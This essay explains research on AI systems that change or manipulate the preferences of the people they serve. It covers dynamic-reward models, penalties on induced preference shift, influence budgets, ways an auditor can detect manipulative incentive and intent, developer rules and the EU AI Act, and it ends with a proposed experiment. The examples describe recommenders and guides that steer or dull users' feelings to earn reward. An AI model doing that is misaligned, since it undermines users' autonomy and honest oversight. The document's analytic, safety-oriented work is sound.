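*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by extending a standard tool, the Markov decision process. In the standard version, the world is in a state *s*, an agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and the agent receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where the function *R* never changes. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

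Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her beliefs, her emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as *s*. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. A DR-MDP may have no best policy, because the policy that one version of the person would rate highest may appal another.

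We can illustrate this with the prison guard and some invented numbers. Each evening, the guide either shows him footage of beatings or leaves him alone. While beatings revolt him, he scores an evening of footage at −10. Once he is calm, he scores it at +1, because it keeps him from feeling sick at work. He always scores an evening without footage at 0. For simplicity, suppose that one evening of footage calms him and one evening without it brings his revulsion back.

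| Whose preferences count | 42 evenings of footage | No footage | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| His on each evening | −10 + 41 × 1 = 31 | 0 | Show the footage |
| His at the end | 42 × 1 = 42 | 0 | Show the footage |
| His at the start | 42 × (−10) = −420 | 0 | Leave him alone |

Systems that recommend videos often work roughly like the top row, since they earn reward whenever the user clicks, however the user's tastes have changed. The guide accepts one bad evening in return for 41 good ones. With only ten evenings, the total would be −1, and it would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, changing the person always becomes optimal over a long enough period if the changed person can give higher average scores than the unchanged one. Short periods aren't safe either, because clickbait can be the best choice for a system that looks only one step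 ahead and so doesn't count the later loss of trust.

Scoring by the final preferences gives the guide even more freedom, because a single evening is enough to make the footage worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots in which people judge answers after reading them.

Using the initial preferences can lock a person into them, even though it seems safer. If the guard's job has hardened him before the sessions start, he scores the footage at +1 from the beginning, and the guide would harden him again whenever his revulsion returned. Using initial preferences can also lead to a change the person later hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep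 him there.

They also compare five less familiar objectives. The table shows how these apply to the guard and to the woman who wants to lose her disgust at recycled water.

| Objective | The guard | The water drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The job would harden him anyway, so the guide would soon favour the footage | Help her, since she would still want to lose her disgust |
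| Serve present preferences, but leave their development exactly as it would have been without the AI | Let the job harden him | Do nothing, because helping would change her |
| Count only the current evening | Leave him alone while he is revolted, but show footage once he is calm | Perhaps skip the exercises, which are unpleasant now and useful later |
| Use one chosen set of values | Depends on the values | Depends on the values |
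| Act only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as doing nothing | Show no footage | Help her, unless some version of her objects |

Carroll and colleagues place CEV in the row about one chosen set of values. The model then doesn't specify how to choose those values, which is the hard part.

The objective in the last row, their own proposal, protects the guard, but they acknowledge that it will often permit only inaction. One reason is that it takes into account every version of the person that some policy could produce. If a manipulative guide could turn the water drinker into someone who treasured her disgust, that hypothetical version's objection would be enough to rule out helping the water drinker as she is now.

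None of the eight objectives can distinguish a good change from a bad one if the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that objectionable influence can seem desirable when an example is given a different story but the same mathematics. The old man revolted by his granddaughter's marriage might score dinners with her husband at −10 before he changes and +1 afterwards, the same scores the guard gives the footage. To distinguish the two cases, the guide, like a system that counts orders, would need information about what each man's revulsion is a response to.

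### Taking away the incentive

An earlier proposal would let a system change people's preferences but penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that they could predict, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They then judged each recommendation by the user's current preferences, her initial ones, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

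In their simulations, a recommender trained only to satisfy users' current preferences scored 7.49 on those, but −0.08 on initial preferences and −1.09 on the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. When all three counted equally in training, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Equal weighting reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the environment to reward manipulation.

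A guide trained this way would lose reward for taking the woman far from the views she would have reached if she had seen the same material in random order. That should discourage it from ordering the material to produce a particular view. The penalty would do less to discourage repetition, because the photographs would dull her disgust in random order too, so the calculation would count that dulling as natural.

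Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove any reward for changing people. They call a part of the world delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberate interference could easily damage it. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

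Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent can still take the short path.

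If designers treated disgust as delicate, the guide could earn reward for teaching the woman biology but none for making her calmer, so it would have no incentive to show her the fortieth photograph of the same sheep. But it might still dull her disgust as a side effect. When Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without stopping it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They say the method is safe only when side effects are unlikely to do harm. That is doubtful for disgust, which ordinary repetition weakens. The method would also give the guide no incentive to do what the water drinker asked for.

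### Limits on total influence

More recently, researchers tend to accept that AI systems will change people and study how much change to allow. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget. They measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under some baseline, then limit both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps.

Suppose the woman's disgust would stay at 1 without the guide but falls from 1 by 2% each evening with it. After *t* evenings the gap is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. If the limit is 0.1, the guide must stop after five evenings, when the gap is 0.096, because a sixth would take it to 0.114. This limit stops small steps from adding up unnoticed, as would the limit the woman could set for herself on the first evening.

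Kanwal and Tran also require that the AI not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences, and that the person, judging by her final preferences, endorse what happened. The hardened guard meets both requirements, because he knows as much as before and is glad of the change. Only the budget could protect him, and whether it does depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes months in his job, a guide that preserved his revulsion might be the one to exceed the budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination.

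A budget also doesn't show whose purposes a change serves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long interaction turns a system's objectives into the user's preferences. If a cloning company paid for the guide, the guide could steer the woman toward cloning and then truthfully report that it was giving her what she wanted.

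The problem also exists for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods wrongly assume values stay stable as generations replace one another and conditions change. It models how the strength of alignment interacts with these changes and with the connections between people. A guide used by millions might stay within each person's budget and still slow or speed up a change in what a society finds disgusting.

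### What can an auditor measure?

A guide can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, so its designers may not know that it does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and discusses how researchers could measure each.

Incentives are probably the easiest to check. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. An auditor can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the guide's actions, through the woman's disgust, to the reward. A guide trained on disgust scores has such a path. For a language model, it is harder to know what belongs in the diagram. The model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, even if its reward creates no such incentive.

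Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective, which doesn't require consciousness. There is no agreed way to measure intent. One approach they discuss is checking whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. An auditor could give the guide simulated users whose disgust never fades. If the guide stopped repeating photographs to these users but kept doing so with everyone else, it was probably using repetition to dull people's disgust.

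Covertness is how hidden the influence is. Auditors can ask the person whether she noticed it, but she may be mistaken, and the question may prompt her to say yes. A better measure might be whether she can predict what the guide will do next and how it will affect her. Carroll and colleagues think that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. This fits the water drinker's case, but it would also count the hardening that the ashamed guard asked for as persuasion.

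Harm is the hardest to measure without taking sides. One definition compares how well off a person is with how well off she would have been without the AI's action. An experiment could estimate what the woman would have thought of cloning without the guide, but supporters and opponents of cloning would disagree about which outcome was worse.

### What developers and the law require

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. It rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The interviews with infertile couples seem to meet this standard, but the fortieth photograph probably doesn't.

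OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, said in its 2025 versions that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. A guide that dropped interviews because they made the woman doubtful about cloning would break this rule if it was promoting its own view.

Neither document seems to have a specific rule for a user who asks an AI to change her feelings. Read strictly, Anthropic's wording might forbid exposure exercises for the water drinker, since the exercises don't work by giving her reasons. But the constitution also gives weight to people's autonomy and what they would endorse on reflection, which favours helping her. OpenAI's rule is less of an obstacle, because the AI would be serving her agenda.

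Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulation only when it meets several conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or do so in effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

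The ban would probably not cover the woman's change of view about cloning, because she has not yet done anything harmful. The guard's case comes closer, because the Act also covers harm to other people. It could apply if the guide's methods impaired his judgment and he joined in the beatings.

The Act has no general exception for people who ask to be changed. Its preamble says the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, when they follow medical standards, for instance on explicit consent. The water drinker isn't ill, so this may not cover her. But she knows the method and it does her little harm, so the ban shouldn't apply to her. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a chatbot that helps people quit smoking in much the same way, since the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm and the chatbot hides nothing.

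The meaning of "purposefully" is less clear. Before the Act's adoption, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify such techniques. This would cover systematic patterns of manipulation but not accidental effects. The paper also warns against relying too heavily on covertness, which is usually a good sign of manipulation but is sometimes misleading.

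### A test for one guided change

A regulator applying these rules would still need evidence of what changed a person's mind. The following experiment is one way to get that evidence in the woman's case. It is a proposal based on the philosophical criteria, not an established method.

Researchers would recruit 1,200 adults who find human cloning revolting. For two weeks, 800 of them would discuss cloning with an AI guide in the evenings. The other 400 would talk with it about unrelated subjects, to show how far ratings drift without guidance on cloning.

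1. **Record the starting point.** On several days before the sessions, participants rate their disgust and give their moral verdict separately. They also answer factual questions about cloning and say which kinds of influence they would refuse.
2. **Give both sides equal vividness.** A supporter and an opponent of cloning each choose half of the interviews, photographs and arguments. Other people rate how vivid each item is, and the researchers adjust the halves until they match. They also fix the number of sessions in advance, so that the guide can't stop at a convenient moment.
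3. **Randomize the order.** Half of the 800 start with in vitro fertilization and work toward cloning. The other half start with cloning.
4. **Vary the repetition.** Half see the photographs and interviews again and again. The other half get the same facts and arguments once, then spend the remaining evenings on unrelated subjects.
5. **Disclose the method.** Half learn before the first session that repetition may dull their disgust and that the guide's order is random. The other half agree beforehand to wait for some details, which they receive after their last rating.
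6. **Test again after a month.** Everyone rates cloning on the last evening and again after a month without the guide. Those who discussed cloning then review all the material on one page and give a final rating.

Some of these steps have precedents. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures shifts in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter the manipulation's effects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares a control condition with attempts to steer people toward two different targets. Researchers could add a similar comparison here by telling one guide to promote cloning and another to oppose it. If both succeeded equally with the same material, people's conclusions would depend more on the guide's aim than on the material.

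The experiment varies order, repetition and disclosure independently, so researchers can use all 800 people to study each one, with 400 on each side of the comparison. They need about 16/*d*² people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, so 400 is enough to detect a difference of 0.2. Testing whether disclosure changes the effect of repetition by 0.2 standard deviations would take about four times as many people.

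| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Verdicts change more than in the unrelated-subject group, and equally with and without repetition | The facts, the arguments or the guide's influence changed people's minds, and repetition added little |
| Repetition lowers disgust but makes no difference to verdicts | The dulling changed only how people felt |
| Verdicts soften only with repetition | Dulling, or the extra time spent on cloning, changed them, so the softening doesn't show that the revulsion was mistaken |
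| Early disclosure makes the change smaller | Part of the change depended on people not knowing the method |
| Disgust and the old verdict both return within a month | The new verdict probably depended on the sessions |
| The two orders still give different verdicts after the final review | The starting point had a lasting effect, which is evidence against a single answer for everyone |
| The two orders give the same verdicts | Order made no detectable difference on average, though repetition may have dulled everyone |

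Agreement between the orders would be more convincing if it also appeared among people who had seen the material only once. Even then, the averages could match if the order moved some people one way and others the opposite way. The experiment also can't show what changed any one participant's mind, because anyone who tries the other order has already seen the material.

The results would apply only to the version of the guide that was tested, so developers would have to test it again if they retrained it or gave it new material. Vividness would also remain hard to measure, because people who already sympathize with infertile couples may rate interviews with them as more vivid than equally good interviews on the other side. The raters should therefore include both supporters and opponents of cloning.

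Nobody should run this experiment on revulsion at beatings, because a successful intervention could leave participants less sensitive to cruelty. Researchers could instead have the guide talk to a simulated guard who asks for more footage of beatings each evening while reporting less and less revulsion. They could check whether the guide warns him, suggests a break or keeps showing him the footage.
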